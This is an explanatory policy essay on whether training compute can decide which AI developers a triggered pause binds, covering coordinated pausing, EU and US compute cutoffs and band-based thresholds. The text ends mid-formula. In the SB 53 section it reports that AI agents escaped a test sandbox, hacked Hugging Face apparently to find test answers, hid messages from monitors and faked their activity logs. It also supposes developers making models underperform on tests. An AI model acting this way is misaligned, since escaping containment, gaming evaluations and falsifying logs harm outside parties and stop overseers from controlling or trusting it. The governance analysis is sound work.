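# Training compute as the test for which AI developers a triggered pause binds

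## What a triggered pause is and why its reach must be defined

A triggered pause is a halt to specified AI development work that starts when one developer's model crosses a set danger threshold, and that binds other developers too. The threshold might concern the ability to break into computer systems without human help, or to assist in making a biological weapon. The rule must specify which other developers have to stop, because the finding about the first model does not settle that. One possible test is training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Existing laws already use it for other purposes, imposing extra duties above 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

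### Training compute

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts those weights repeatedly until the model does well at some task, and every adjustment takes many additions and multiplications. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one such arithmetic step ("floating-point" refers to the format in which the computer stores the numbers). Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, under a stated rule about which stages of training count.

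Suppose a developer owns 10,000 chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second. Together they would take a million seconds, about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros). With a tenth of the chips, the same job would take nearly four months, but the total would still be 10^25 FLOP. FLOP is often confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed, because the names are similar.

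Developers train a large model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in large amounts of text or other data, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make the right answer more likely. Post-training is any later training of the same model. It includes fine-tuning, which uses smaller and more carefully chosen sets of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the software scores the model's attempts at tasks and reinforces the behavior that led to high scores. Different companies can carry out the two stages. Some developers publish their models' weights, which makes the models "open-weight", and anyone with enough chips can then continue the training.

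More training compute has tended to give more capable models. In *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and Schuett attribute the field's recent progress to more compute, larger datasets and models with more parameters (weights). They add that scaling up can also produce new capabilities that nobody intended or predicted, some of them possibly dangerous. It is harder to say how closely compute tracks capability across developers, which matters a great deal for a rule based on compute. A rule-maker might still choose compute because a developer knows roughly how much a model will take before training starts, whereas nobody can test the model for dangerous capabilities until it exists.

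### The coordinated pausing scheme

*Coordinated pausing* is also where the idea of a triggered pause gets its most careful early treatment. The proposal has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of these tests, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models and publishes no related research.
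3. Other developers receive notice of the failure. They too stop developing and deploying similar models and hold back related research.
4. The developer contains the model, works out why it failed and puts safeguards in place, perhaps with an auditor's help.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold, which may need to be stricter than the danger threshold that started the pause.

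A triggered pause starts with a failed test, unlike a general moratorium, which stops everyone on a set date. The failed test also creates the difficulty at step 3, which involves both telling the other developers and stopping them. Each requires deciding who those developers are.

The rule can be loose about who receives the notice. Alaga and Schuett list three ways to deliver it: the developer can write to its competitors directly, announce the incident publicly, or tell a third party, such as an auditor or a regulator, who passes it on. A public announcement reaches everybody, so it needs no list of recipients. The rule needs to be more precise about who must pause, because a company that has to stop training runs, withdraw a product or restrict access to a model already on sale will want to know exactly why the rule covers it.

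In the paper, which models a pause covers depends on two terms, "frontier" and "similar". The scheme covers only frontier models. Alaga and Schuett borrow a definition under which such a model is close to or above the average capability of the most capable existing models, and also differs from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. Applying this definition to a rival's unreleased model requires knowing how capable that model is, and in the first days of a pause often nobody outside the rival will know. Alaga and Schuett suggest that "similar" models might resemble each other in architecture, size, training data or compute, "to name just a few criteria", and leave the choice of measures and thresholds to later research. The original scheme therefore already includes compute as one possible measure for step 3, but sets no threshold for it.

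How much this gap matters depends on who runs the scheme. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. Under purely voluntary pausing, the other developers that pause are those that give in to public pressure. Under a contract between developers, they are the signatories. Where several developers hire the same auditor and agree to stop when it reports a failure, they are the auditor's clients. In the contract and auditor versions, membership defines the group but leaves out every developer that never signed. The problem becomes unavoidable only in the fourth version, where the law requires the pause. A developer reports its failed test to a regulator, which alerts other developers and asks them to suspend similar activities. The regulator then needs a boundary that a company can read in advance and that will hold up when a company disputes it.

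### Pauses and proposals in 2026

By 2026 developers were pausing only their own work over dangerous capabilities. On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the episode forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

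The case closest to a triggered pause came two weeks later, with an unreleased model called Astra. On August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would reach the company's "critical" cybersecurity threshold. A model at that level can find and develop zero-day exploits, attacks on software flaws unknown to the software's maker, without human intervention. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reports that the company paused the internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. That is narrower than the second step of the 2023 scheme, which would have stopped further training of the model. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still called the evidence preliminary and said that Astra "may" meet the threshold. Fried's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful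 cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that by September 1 OpenAI was planning a broad release, with the strongest cyber abilities open only to a limited group of testers.

The threshold belongs to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a company policy, so OpenAI alone decided when the pause began and what it covered. Anthropic, Google and Meta learned of the pause from the news and had no duty to do anything. A rule extending the pause to them would have had to stop them based on a "cannot rule out" finding about another company's model, so it would be especially important for the rule to cover the right companies.

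Between the two OpenAI episodes, employees of the leading developers published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories, among them Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause. The statement also leaves open who would be subject to the tools.

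A week later the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, went further in *How to pace the US frontier*. The first of its four options is a temporary pause, mandated by the US government, on improving the capabilities of frontier models, including models that companies use only internally. One way to enforce it would be to make companies use all their computing power to serve existing models to outside customers, leaving none for training. The group regards the pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready. Its trigger is also looser than a failed test at one company. The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin around when AI fully automates software engineering, but its members disagree about whether to begin sooner.

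The option applies to "frontier AI companies", a phrase the group never defines, though one of its risk calculations assumes that there are three. One advantage the group sees in compute-based slowdowns is that they would fall on all frontier companies equally and so give a government no way to punish one it dislikes. But this holds only once somebody has settled which companies count as frontier, because an official who can decide that case by case has a fairly direct way to punish one.

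A domestic rule also leaves out every foreign developer by design. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by about four to eight months, and that China would need roughly a year to catch up if US companies halted. It expects catching up to take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

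Amodei has since published two essays. One of them, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), proposed three steps in September: outside evaluators working inside each frontier company with employee-like access, coordination among frontier companies in democratic countries on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The plan's coverage therefore depends partly on where a company is located. The outline of the steps does not define "frontier" numerically, and Amodei states that pacing does not mean halting model training.

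*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and sets out five principles for legislation instead. According to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, the framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. In a follow-up the next day, Parekh (2026) reported that Amodei had considered limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities research, but now prefers rules that block any model that reaches a capability threshold without matching safety and security.

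If a government judges each model on its own test results, no developer has to stop because of a competitor's model, and there are no "others" to define. But the government still needs to know whose models to test, and "at or near the frontier" is no more exact than the 2023 wording. Testing each model separately also does little about the weeks between one company's failed test and the next company's. Those weeks matter because, as Amodei wrote in a passage quoted by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was explaining why Anthropic's voluntary delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model was a substantial sacrifice.

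### Two errors and an invented example

A rule for which other developers must pause can wrongly leave out a developer whose model has the dangerous capability, or stop one whose model does not. Alaga and Schuett weigh the same two errors when they discuss the trigger. They want the danger threshold set very high because a pause is so intrusive, but they also want it to catch every dangerous model. They observe that under voluntary pausing, a single developer who does not take part might be enough to cause severe harm, and that a pause could cost a developer millions or even billions of dollars in revenue.

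Both errors also affect how developers behave. If a developer expects the rule to miss its closest rival, it has a reason not to look hard for dangerous capabilities in its own model, since finding one would give the rival a lead. Alaga and Schuett note that a lagging developer might want to trigger a pause to catch up. A rule that stops too many companies strengthens that incentive, because the developer could gain more when the pause stops more of its competitors.

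The six developers in the table below are invented. Their figures are in units of 10^25 FLOP, so A's total of 6 means 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Developer A is the triggering developer, whose model has failed a test for dangerous capabilities.

| Developer | Pretraining | Post-training | Total | The model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 6 | Failed the test and started the pause |
| B | 20 | 10 | 30 | Weaker than A's |
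| C | 2 | 3 | 5 | Equal to A's |
| D | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 | Distilled from a stronger model; nearly equal to A's |
| E | 8 | 0 | 8 | Generates video; harmless |
| F | 4, by another company | 0.2 | 0.2 or 4.2 | Built on an open-weight model |

If the aim is to stop the developers who have the dangerous capability now, the pause should bind C and probably D, but not B or E. Training compute is little help in identifying these developers. D used a quarter as much as A and has almost the same abilities, while E used more than A to train a model that can do none of the things that worried the evaluators.

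Whether the pause should bind B depends on what the pause is for. B's model is weaker than A's today, so if only present capability matters, stopping B is a mistake. But Alaga and Schuett want developers to pause similar models partly to keep the same capability from emerging in them, and a company that could afford 30 units may need only one improved training method to match A's result. Someone who cares mostly about the next six months could reasonably want the pause to bind B. A regulator has to choose between these aims before it can judge whether any compute figure is right.

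F used 0.2 units of compute to further train a model that another company had trained with 4 units. F could honestly report its training compute as either 0.2 or 4.2 units, and the two figures may fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

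## Fixed cutoffs in law: 10^25 and 10^26 operations

A regulator who needs a boundary for a pause could borrow one of the compute figures that legislators have been writing into rules since 2023. These figures are fixed cutoffs, which stay the same until somebody amends the rule. The European Union chose 10^25 operations and the US government chose 10^26, and most later laws and bills have reused one or the other. The enacted laws require a developer that crosses the cutoff to report, test or publish something, but no legislature wrote either number to decide who must stop work because of another company's model.

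### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts extra duties on "general-purpose" models (those able to do many kinds of task) that pose what it calls systemic risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes two ways a model can enter this group under Article 51. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It also qualifies if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, based on criteria such as its number of parameters, its training data and its number of users.

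Under the first route, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk.

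A developer whose model crosses the threshold, or is going to, must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a particular model, but the order binds only that developer.

Article 51 also lets the Commission amend the figure as technology changes, through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation to which the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object. Heim and Koessler think the Commission will have to use this power, because they read "the most advanced" models as a group that changes over time. If the legislators had meant the most advanced models of 2024, they argue, the text would have given a date.

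### 10^26 in American law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Companies working on a model above it had to report the model to the federal government, describe how they protected its weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. For models that learn mainly from biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Specialized biology tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, according to Heim and Koessler, so nearly all of them would have fallen below the general threshold. By mid-2024, one model had an estimated total above the biological threshold, and no developer had officially reported a model above the general one.

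The order's third threshold, for hardware, required companies to report any computing cluster they owned with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second, whether or not they had trained anything large. A cluster running continuously at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

The Secretary of Commerce was supposed to update all three figures regularly. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and Congress has passed no law to replace it.

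California kept the 10^26 cutoff in Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. According to National Law Review's summary, the law defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The statutory definitions that the California Department of Technology publishes also count as a "frontier developer" anyone who has started training such a model and intends to use that much compute, so a company can come under the law on the first day of a training run. A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in revenue, together with its affiliates, in the preceding calendar year.

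The law applies its lighter duties to all frontier developers and reserves the heavier ones for large developers. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, a company that meets only the compute test publishes a high-level transparency report. A large frontier developer also publishes a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion in damage. The law prescribes no standard for these documents. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it listed the other main duties, which require companies to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, send it confidential summaries of risk assessments for models they use only internally, and protect whistleblowers.

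The legislators recognized that the threshold could leave out dangerous models. They found that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be necessary (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Changing the threshold also requires legislation. An earlier version of the bill let the state's attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but lawmakers replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's list of agency reports.

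New York and Illinois followed with similar frameworks, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) traces to SB 53. New York's RAISE Act also defines a frontier model by compute (Lawfare) and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) finds that all three state laws are built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The compute definition would not help a regulator in any of these states stop a second company because of a first company's test result.

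### Federal bills in 2026

The debate in Washington has been about whether to adopt the European figure. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, including startups. At the end of November, Sacks added that the cutoff is about 100 times lower than the roughly 10^27 operations used to train the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

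Four days later, however, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish said that Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53 and had been recommending 10^25 since June. He expects the lower threshold to burden Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do and so has more models between the two thresholds.

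Sacks and McCandlish can both be right about the numbers because they measure the frontier differently. Sacks looks at the size of the largest training runs, and by that measure 10^25 operations is far too low for a rule about frontier companies. McCandlish looks at what the models can do, and by that measure 10^26 is too high. Legislators have to choose between these measures before the choice of number means much.

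Another federal proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, uses spending instead of operations. Press reports describe its test as $100 million of spending on compute combined with a revenue threshold. Spending is easier to check from a company's accounts, but as chips get cheaper, $100 million buys more operations each year, so the test exempts increasingly large models.

### Above, at or below the frontier

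Heim and Koessler write that a legislator can set a cutoff to catch only models above the current frontier, also those at the frontier, or also some below it.

A cutoff above the frontier applies to nobody on the day it takes effect. It catches the next generation of models, whose abilities are hardest to predict, but misses existing models that may already be dangerous. A cutoff at the frontier also catches the best current models, so a government can check what their developers say about them. A cutoff below the frontier provides a margin of safety but burdens many companies whose models turn out to be harmless. When Heim and Koessler were writing in mid-2024, the American order's cutoff was above the frontier and the EU's was at it. Inflection-2 was the one model on the EU market with officially reported training compute above 10^25 operations, and outside estimates put a few others above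 that level, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

Those positions did not last, because training runs keep growing. Heim and Koessler use a growth rate of about fourfold a year, or tenfold in about 20 months. The table extrapolates from their ranges for July 2024, moving each range up tenfold every 20 months. Actual growth may have been faster or slower.

| Position | July 2024 | About March 2026 | About November 2027 |
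|---|---|---|---|
| Above the frontier | 10^26 to 10^27 | 10^27 to 10^28 | 10^28 to 10^29 |
| At the frontier | 10^25 to 10^26 | 10^26 to 10^27 | 10^27 to 10^28 |
| Below the frontier | 10^24 to 10^25 | 10^25 to 10^26 | 10^26 to 10^27 |

On these figures, the 10^26 line caught only future models in 2024, catches current frontier models in 2026, and will catch models behind the frontier before the end of 2027. The 10^25 line already catches models behind the frontier. No legislature decided on these changes. Sacks's figure of 10^27 for the leading models fits the middle column quite well.

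The number of covered models grows along with the runs. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from a research group that tracks AI trends, identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 in its dataset. That October, outside analysts still put only a few models over the line, among them recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Epoch AI's projection, published in May 2025, was for about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The range is wide:

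| Epoch AI's scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

The conservative scenario assumes investment levels off once the clusters now under construction are finished. The aggressive scenario assumes a trillion-dollar cluster by 2030 and many more companies training near the limit.

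Epoch AI counts models, not developers, so a pause would bind fewer companies than the count of models. But the count includes only "notable" models that involved a new training run of their own. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. The count also becomes less complete as a cutoff falls further behind the frontier. For 10^23 FLOP, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely to be over the cutoff in 2025 but classed only 156 of them as notable. A regulator using an old cutoff would therefore probably find more companies over it than the projection suggests.

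Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to raise the cutoff regularly or deal with many more models above it. But as training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability, so a cutoff meant to catch that level should come down. Heim and Koessler describe the result as a possible dilemma. A lower cutoff covers many startups and academic groups, while a higher one misses models as capable as those that first worried legislators. If the cutoff stays fixed, both problems grow, because more harmless developers exceed it as compute gets cheaper and the models just below it become more capable.

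### SB 53 and the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face was the first public test of whether a law with a compute threshold would cover a serious event. The law did not cover it, and people disagree about why.

The escape began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. The models found an unknown flaw in a service that fetched software packages, used it to reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

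At a state hearing on August 10, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Press accounts suggest that the official meant the law's criteria for which incidents must be reported, though "threshold" could also refer to the compute line. According to KQED, developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, gives much the same explanation and quotes the office as saying that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

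According to IT之家, McCandlish says the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10^26 threshold alone. California reviewed its AI safety laws after the breach. Governor Newsom ordered the report in September through *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cited cases of AI agents working to defeat their developers' security protocols, and the state's Government Operations Agency released it on November 18.

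The state's own summary, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), emphasizes issues other than compute. The report recommends that the state set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and widen the reporting of safety incidents. It would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The recommendation on incident reporting suggests that the report's authors saw a problem in the definition of a reportable incident, but it doesn't show what they thought about compute. The summary also says that "all AI companies must follow" the baseline standards, which would reach well beyond SB 53's large frontier developers.

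SB 53's wording leaves some room for McCandlish's explanation. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two, theft of a frontier model's weights and loss of control of a frontier model, count only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. No such harm occurred at Hugging Face. The fourth requires no injury. It applies when a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.

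Mission Local reports that, according to the nonprofit evaluator METR, the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, and a lawyer could argue about whether that covers hiding from OpenAI. But the fourth kind applies only to a "frontier model", so it would not apply if the models involved took less than 10^26 operations to train. Companies mostly keep these totals secret, and the public does not know whether the models were above that threshold.

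So the compute cutoff may have mattered, but lowering it would probably not have been enough. If California had used 10^25 operations, OpenAI could still have pointed to the absence of injuries and to the evaluation exception. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, partly because its focus on the largest models could "give the public a false sense of security", but later signed SB 53, which has a compute cutoff. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that by August 2026 OpenAI was also asking the state to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards.

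The episode matters for a triggered pause mainly because a pause can start only if somebody finds out about the first model. In California, that information came from a company's own announcement rather than from the reporting law.

### When the same number carries a pause

A government could adopt one of these cutoffs unchanged and require every developer above it to stop when one developer's model fails a test.

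Wrongly covering a harmless company would do more damage under the pause rule than under SB 53, because the company would have to halt its training runs instead of publishing some documents. For this reason, Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute as an initial filter for deciding where to look, and object to using it alone to decide which protective measures a company must take. They argue that compute is a crude proxy for what a model can do and a cruder one for risk. They allow an exception when the cutoff is so high that it affects only a handful of rich companies. The 10^26 line might have qualified in 2024, but it would be harder to defend on that basis with 30 models above it, and would not qualify with 235.

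Heim and Koessler also accept precautionary measures triggered by compute, provided that a company can drop them after showing that its model is safe. A workable pause could take this form, with every developer above the threshold stopping at once and those whose models lack the dangerous ability being released after testing. The EU's rebuttable presumption already has this structure. But proving that a model cannot do something is hard, as they point out, and a company that wants to be released has a reason to make its model perform badly on the tests. Testing also takes time, so a harmless developer might spend most of a short pause waiting for a decision. The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold would involve a similar delay, during which a dangerous model could continue training.

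A pause rule also gives developers a stronger incentive than a disclosure law to stay under the threshold. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is hard to game, since a developer who uses less will generally get a weaker and so less risky model. That is convincing for large cuts, but a developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could trim it by 6 percent and lose hardly any capability. Under a disclosure law this saves some paperwork, which is seldom worth the trouble, whereas under the pause rule it could let the company keep training for months while its larger competitors have to stop.

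SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold makes sense in a disclosure law, because small companies have less capacity to write frameworks and reports. It would work poorly in a pause, because the danger from a model does not depend on its developer's sales last year. A well-funded startup can train a very large model before it has sold much, and a pause that copied the whole California definition would let that startup continue.

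Some lawmakers who want to limit development work have not used a fixed cutoff. In December California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would cap the share of computing power that large labs can devote to self-improving AI. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill applies to the five fastest-moving labs, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. A rule for a fixed number of labs cannot grow to cover hundreds of companies, but it needs some way to rank labs and would miss the sixth, however dangerous its model was.

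The most basic problem is that a fixed cutoff has no connection to the model that triggered the pause. When a model fails a test, its training compute is clearly enough to produce the tested ability. If that compute was 6 × 10^25 FLOP and the cutoff is 10^26, the cutoff is too high. The regulator cannot act on this until the cutoff changes, which requires a delegated act in the EU and a new statute in California.

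### The two cutoffs applied to the invented example

Developer A's training compute totals 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the 10^25 cutoff but below the 10^26 cutoff.

| Developer | Total (units of 10^25 FLOP) | Over the 10^26 line? | Over the 10^25 line? | The model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | No | Yes | Failed the test |
| B | 30 | Yes | Yes | Weaker than A's |
| C | 5 | No | Yes | Equal to A's |
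| D | 1.5 | No | Yes | Nearly equal to A's |
| E | 8 | No | Yes | Generates video; harmless |
| F | 0.2 or 4.2 | No | Depends on the count | Built on an open-weight model |

With a cutoff of 10^26 operations, the pause binds only B, whose model is weaker than the one that failed. A and C are below the cutoff, so C can continue even though its model is as dangerous as A's. The rule could bind A by name as the triggering developer. But if the duty to report failed tests uses the same cutoff, A doesn't have to report its failure, and there may be no pause unless it chooses to.

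The 10^25 line does much better. It binds A, C and D, the developers that have the ability now, and B, which a regulator may or may not want to include. Its only clear mistake is binding E, which a procedure like the EU's rebuttal could release. Whether it binds F depends on whether the regulator counts the 4 units that another company used to train the original model.

This line looks better in the example than it would in practice, though, because the example has no weak developers at 2 or 3 units, and the real industry of 2026 probably has many. The line also only just covers D. If D had trained the same model with 0.9 units, it would be free to continue.

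The better result would not last either. If every total in the table grew tenfold, as it would in 20 months at the 2024 growth rate, and the models still stood in the same relation to one another, the 10^26 line would bind exactly the developers that the 10^25 line binds today. The 10^25 line would bind all six, including F on its lower count of 2 units.

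## Bands measured from the triggering model

A compute band takes its cutoff from the model that failed the test. When a pause begins, the regulator determines how much compute that model took to train and divides it by a number the rule fixes in advance. The result is the cutoff, and the pause applies to every developer whose largest model took at least that much compute. If developer A's model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP and the rule divides by 3, the cutoff is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If a different model triggered a later pause, the cutoff would change without an amendment to the statute.

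### The test

Let T be the training compute of the triggering model. The regulator divides T by the band width, w, to get the band floor, T/w. The pause binds a developer if any of its models, released or not, was trained with at least that much compute.

The test uses a developer's largest model because it is meant to reach organizations that could produce a model like A's, and a company that has managed one large training run can generally manage another. It counts unreleased models because a company can use a model internally for months before selling it. OpenAI had not released Astra in August, when it paused some of its work on the model.

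A band has no upper edge. The pause binds any developer that used at least T/w of training compute, even one that used fifty times T, on the reasoning that any developer that used more than A had enough compute to do what A did.

A rule-writer also has to decide when the test applies. If the regulator applies it only when the pause begins, a developer just under the floor of T/w can spend the pause training a model many times larger. Applying it every day closes that gap by limiting developers outside the pause to models below the floor. For a run already under way, the rule could count the compute the developer intends to use, as California's definition of a frontier developer does. Otherwise a company could lawfully start an enormous run and then have to stop partway, when its running total reached the floor.

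### Other cutoffs that move

A frontier-connected threshold also moves, but it follows the largest training run so far, regardless of who did it or whether the resulting model is dangerous. In the invented example, the largest run is B's, at 30 units of 10^25 FLOP. A threshold at a tenth of that would be 3 units and cover A, B, C and E. A threshold at a third would be 10 units and cover only B, so A's model would trigger a pause that did not bind A. This cannot happen with a band, because the triggering model's compute, T, is always at least the band's lower limit, T/w.

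The main attraction of a threshold tied to the frontier is that it covers a fairly steady number of models. A forecast published in April 2025, extrapolating from current trends, gave a median of 165 released models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90 percent interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). For a threshold at a tenth of the largest run, the forecast range was 6 to 35 models in the coming years.

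The end of 2028 is two years away and developers keep most of their totals secret, so any count today relies on outside estimates. Epoch AI's slightly later projection was about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. A constant growth rate between those figures would give about 120 at the end of 2028, nearly 50% more than the April median but within its interval.

The two kinds of threshold currently coincide if David Sacks is right that the leading models took roughly 10^27 operations, because a tenth of the largest run would be 10^26, the same as the American cutoff. Epoch AI's count of 30 models would then be near the top of the April forecast's range of 6 to 35. On that forecast, the fixed threshold would cover about 81 models in two years, while the frontier-connected one would still cover at most 35. These figures leave out unreleased models, which a band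 counts, so they probably understate how many models a band would cover.

A scheduled cutoff rises on dates the government publishes in advance. One proposal for limiting training runs would set two compute thresholds. Inspectors would oversee any run above the lower one, and runs above the higher one would be banned by default. Both thresholds would rise a little every day, to avoid a sudden jump in capabilities at the end of a pause. An international board of experts could vote to lower them after a discovery that made training more efficient.

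Any developer can look up what a scheduled cutoff will be on the day its training run ends, but legislators have to guess how fast training compute will grow. If they had set the cutoff at 10^26 in February 2025, when xAI released the first model known to exceed that line, and raised it fourfold a year, it would have reached about 1.1 × 10^27 by November 2026. That is slightly above Sacks's figure for the leading models, so the law might have covered no developers.

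### What legislators have done instead

As of early December 2026, no law or bill appears to use a band tied to a triggering model. In *Explaining frontier model*, Rijo (2026) describes "frontier" as a label whose meaning shifts, but which the EU and the US states tie to fixed compute figures. Federal legislators have mostly done the same, while disagreeing about who may change the figure.

The main example is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July. It has sponsors from both parties and went to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill defines a frontier model by the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could change the threshold by regulation, but only upward. The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, even though those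 advances are the main reason a regulator might need to lower the threshold. Reviews would take place at least every two years, and a new threshold could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. At fourfold annual growth, the compute used in the largest training runs doubles in 180 days and grows sixteenfold in two years.

Another federal bill would give officials even less discretion. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

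The FRONTIER Act also comes closest among these bills to authorizing a pause. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend the training, internal use or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone else taking part in the suspended work. By default, it would also cover modified versions of the model and models trained on it. But a competitor that had independently reached the same ability could continue until the Secretary issued a separate order against it.

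Some writers have suggested making the definitions relative to the frontier. The Institute for Law & AI proposes that legislators add a purpose clause, which could limit later updates to models that are "the most advanced models to date" in at least one domain. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. Both approaches would follow the frontier in general but would not respond to one model's failed test.

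Proposals for slowing AI development tend to treat the choice of which developers to cover as secondary. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of its computing power that a company spends on making models more capable. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year the "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast progress driven by AI doing AI research. They discuss in an appendix how to limit such a scheme to frontier companies.

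### Choosing the width

It is hard to say whether 3 is a sensible width until one converts it into time. If the largest training runs grow by a factor of g each year, they grow by g^(m/12) in m months. Setting that equal to w and solving for m gives

months of lead = 12 × log w / log g

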